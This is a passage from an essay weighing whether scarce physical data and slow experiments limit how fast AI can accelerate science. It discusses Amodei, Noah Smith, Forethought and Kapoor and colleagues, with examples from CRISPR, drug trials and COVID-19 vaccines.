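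Rare disasters are another exception. If a large tsunami strikes a coast once every 1,000 years on average, there is a 90% chance that a century of measurements contains none. Measuring the true frequency directly would take several thousand years, but engineers need to know now how high to build the sea wall. They depend on traces of earlier tsunamis, such as sand the waves carried inland. Geologists had found sand left on Japan's north-east coast by a tsunami in 869 well before another tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011.

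Missed observations can have practical consequences even when the event was recent. Apparently nobody tested the live wild mammals on sale at the Huanan market in Wuhan before the authorities closed it on 1 January 2020. Testing them might have settled whether the COVID-19 pandemic began there. The answer would help governments decide how much to spend on controlling the wildlife trade and how much on laboratory safety, although they can improve both without it.

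Irrecoverable data can matter well beyond the field of history, especially when people want to compare the present with the past or estimate how often something rare happens. But the loss of such data seldom makes a technology impossible.

### A century of biology in a decade

Some people accept these limits and still expect enormous progress. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei names missing data as one of the limits on what intelligence can achieve. He gives the example of particle physicists, who have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

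Amodei nevertheless guesses that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory work. He thinks AI could invent new ways to measure things, and that people who expect little from it in biology wrongly imagine it only analysing data.

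Speeding up the 100-week project tenfold would require cutting the experiments from 40 weeks to ten, even if the reasoning were instant. Amodei argues that progress in biology depends mostly on a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give scientists new tools, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent is the limit, and AI could supply much more of it.

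That inference is weaker than it looks, because scientists who make one big discovery also attract money, equipment and good students. Their later success may owe as much to better laboratories as to talent. But even if talent explains only half of the pattern, millions of capable AI researchers could make a large difference.

Amodei also expects better drugs to need smaller trials. To detect a drug's effect, a trial must record about 300 heart attacks if the drug prevents 28% of heart attacks, but only about 65 if it prevents half. The effect of the COVID-19 vaccines was so large that the companies behind them could show it within months.

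He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because many experiments have to follow one another and too many would have to work the first time. Liang calculates that if each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only 37%.

All of this is consistent with DeBardeleben's view that physical evidence will become scarce as reasoning becomes plentiful, since evidence can be scarce even as its supply grows tenfold. The disagreement is about how far scientists can get around the scarcity. That depends largely on how much unused information existing data hold, how many experiments can run in parallel, and how far people can trust simulations.

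### How much unused information existing data hold

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, predicted in October 2026 that the next few decades would be a golden age of science. He argues that the number of researchers no longer depends on how many people are born and trained, because companies can build more computers and run more AI agents. These agents can also read everything that scientists have published, which no person can do.

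There is good evidence that published papers contain overlooked discoveries. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two sets of papers. One reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers turn white and numb in the cold. The two groups of researchers hardly read each other's work. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later found that it helped some patients. AI agents could look for thousands of such connections, though each would still need a trial.

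In Smith's own example, thousands of OpenAI's agents examined an existing atlas of how disrupting different genes affects cells in the mouse brain. OpenAI estimated that the same analysis would have taken people several months to a year. The agents reproduced what human analysts had found and added new leads, some relevant to brain disease. The new leads show that there was more to learn from the atlas, but nobody will know how many of them are right until laboratories test them.

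For most of the 25 years it took to turn CRISPR into a general tool for editing genes, the necessary data did not exist. Amodei uses this delay to argue that discoveries often come years later than they could have, since scientists had known about the natural system since the 1980s. In 1987 Japanese researchers reported strange repeats in the DNA of a bacterium, but they had no way to tell what the repeats were for. Around 2005, after laboratories had sequenced many more viruses, several groups noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched some of these viruses. An experiment in 2007 showed that this DNA protects bacteria from infection, and in 2011 another team found a piece of RNA that the cutting enzyme needs. Gene editing followed within two years. A better reasoner might have saved some of the time after 2005.

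Smith also says that AI will remove delays in developing theories, but his examples suggest that these delays were often short. James Watson and Francis Crick needed about a year to work out the structure of DNA once the necessary data were available. If scientists spend nine years collecting data and one year explaining them, instant explanations would make the whole process only 11% faster.

In Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, Smith accepts that where data are sparse, people and AI can do little more than guess and suggest what to measure. He also argues that AI might learn more from existing data. Scientists have mostly looked for laws simple enough to write in a few lines, but nature may also contain reliable patterns too complicated for anyone to hold in mind. AI might find and use such patterns in biology or materials science. AlphaFold2 is probably an example, since it predicts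 how proteins fold without giving biologists a short rule.

On the other side, Noahpinion quotes an argument that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so improvements eventually become small, like polishing a ball that is already nearly round. The data processing inequality supports an upper bound but does not show how close scientists are to it.

DeBardeleben cites an experiment in which a system may have run short of new directions. Pal and colleagues let the system combine scientific concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, it was still adding concepts, but they no longer took it further from where it had started. The result shows that a growing number of ideas is poor evidence of progress. It does not show that the literature had no new directions left, because a better system might have found more.

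This question also underlies a dispute between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander. Pinker argues that any intelligent system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that AI keeps getting more intelligent and will eventually surpass people. Both claims can be true. Pinker's point rules out learning physics from three frames of a falling apple, but an AI system could still use the observations of the past few centuries much better than people have.

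### How many experiments can run side by side

Suppose a new treatment needs eight rounds of mouse experiments, each lasting three months and depending on the results of the one before. It will take two years, however many mice the laboratory buys. If 100 laboratories each develop a different treatment, all 100 can be ready after two years. Running experiments in parallel therefore produces more treatments but doesn't deliver the first one any sooner. If AI chooses the experiments well enough that only four rounds are needed, the wait falls to one year.

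Amodei, a former biologist, thinks that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent in this way. But the history of CRISPR shows that discoveries can depend on each other in ways that are hard to see in advance. Scientists could find the repeats without sequencing viruses, but they needed viral sequences to explain them.

Running more experiments at once also takes more equipment. DeBardeleben imagines AI agents that propose 10,000 materials for an extreme environment. Simulations reduce these to 40, the laboratory chooses six to make, and the instrument schedule has room for only two. Doubling the number of agents would still leave room for only two, but a second instrument might make room for four.

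Money can buy some of this capacity. Tomašev and colleagues point out that many companies already run experiments for others, especially in biotechnology, so an AI system could order tests from them. This works best for standard procedures on materials that anyone can obtain. It helps much less in fields such as volcanology, where companies cannot produce the eruptions that researchers need to study.

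The evidence therefore supports Amodei's view in parts of chemistry and cell biology, where automated laboratories already run hundreds of tests in a few days. Elsewhere, the speed of progress depends partly on how many laboratories governments and companies build. If AI makes the world richer, as Smith expects, they could spend some of that money on laboratories as well as data centres.

### How far people can trust simulations

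Amodei hopes that AI will produce better cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict how drugs affect people. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If simulations could weed out enough failures before trials to raise that to one in three, the same number of patients and doctors would produce about three times as many approved drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.

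Replacing trials with simulations altogether would require much more trust in the simulations. A heart simulation based on what most doctors believed in the 1980s might well have predicted that suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives, but the drugs that did this turned out to kill people. A drug that works in a new way is especially likely to involve biology that no simulation includes.

DeBardeleben argues that measurements become more valuable as simulations spread, and the results for simulated polymers fit this argument. Companies could use data from old trials to test how far to trust a simulation of a drug. They could give the simulation only what scientists knew before a trial and check whether it predicts the outcome. If it correctly predicted hundreds of trials whose results it had not been given, including the surprising failures, regulators would have good reason to accept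 it for similar drugs.

Such a record would take time to build for new kinds of drugs, so for some years simulations will probably reduce the number of trials more than they shorten each one.

### Whether better learners could manage with less data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow but not stop an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. It also argues that AI would go on to automate most jobs.

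The central argument is that AI researchers, human or artificial, will invent learning methods that need far fewer examples. AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a program trained to play chess cannot play Go. The human brain evolved among hunters but can learn string theory. A method that AI develops on computer tasks could therefore work well in offices and factories too. For most jobs, 1,000 people could wear cameras and record their screens for four months, which would give an AI system more than 300 years of experience.

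Forethought expects two delays. Developers now improve their models partly by paying human experts for good examples, but an AI system that surpasses the experts will have to produce better examples itself. Models also learned today's techniques from millions of pages that people wrote, and no such pages will exist for techniques that AI has just invented. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It is less confident about the preceding stage, the automation of AI research, which it thinks a lack of data could significantly delay.

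The argument is fairly convincing for AI research, where a computer can run the experiment and score the result, but it applies only partly to other sciences. A better learner would help wherever measurements are few but informative. However, Forethought discusses work that people already do everyday, so filming it is enough to produce data. If a materials scientist might want to compare 100,000 new alloys, someone would first have to make them.

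Even for jobs, four months of recordings would miss slow consequences, such as whether a new roof leaks in its second winter. Similarly, a one-year trial of hip implants would miss most of the wear.

### How quickly people change the way they test things

Some delays come from the time people take to adapt, rather than from missing knowledge or the speed of nature. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. All eight researchers interviewed by Hebenstreit and colleagues, including those who expected large gains in some tasks, named the time scientists need to adopt new tools as a critical bottleneck.

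Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research by itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. These results may soon be out of date, and the team plans to repeat the tests with newer models.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who lists legal requirements and people's habits among the limits on progress, and argues that even a superintelligence could not eliminate the time that experiments take. Their views differ in emphasis. Amodei thinks AI will gradually find ways around most obstacles, while Kapoor and colleagues think people have to reform the institutions. For example, they respond to the objection that clinical trials take years by asking which parts of a trial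 could safely be faster.

DeBardeleben adds that some decisions will stay with people no matter how capable AI becomes. An AI system can estimate the risk of an experiment, but a person or institution has to accept responsibility for going ahead.

COVID-19 vaccines show how much such decisions can affect the speed of measurement. Moderna finalised its vaccine's design in January 2020, within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome, and US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Even an AI system that designed it instantly would have saved only a few days. Pfizer's trial of a similar vaccine followed about 43,000 people in their daily lives until 170 of them had caught the disease.

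Researchers could have recorded infections much faster by deliberately exposing volunteers to the virus. In 2021, Britain allowed a small study of this kind that did not test a vaccine, and about half of the participants became infected within days. A vaccine trial run this way in spring 2020 might have given an early answer with a few hundred people. But it would have put them at risk before doctors had a good treatment, and a few hundred healthy young adults could not have shown how well the vaccine protected the elderly or whether it had rare side effects.
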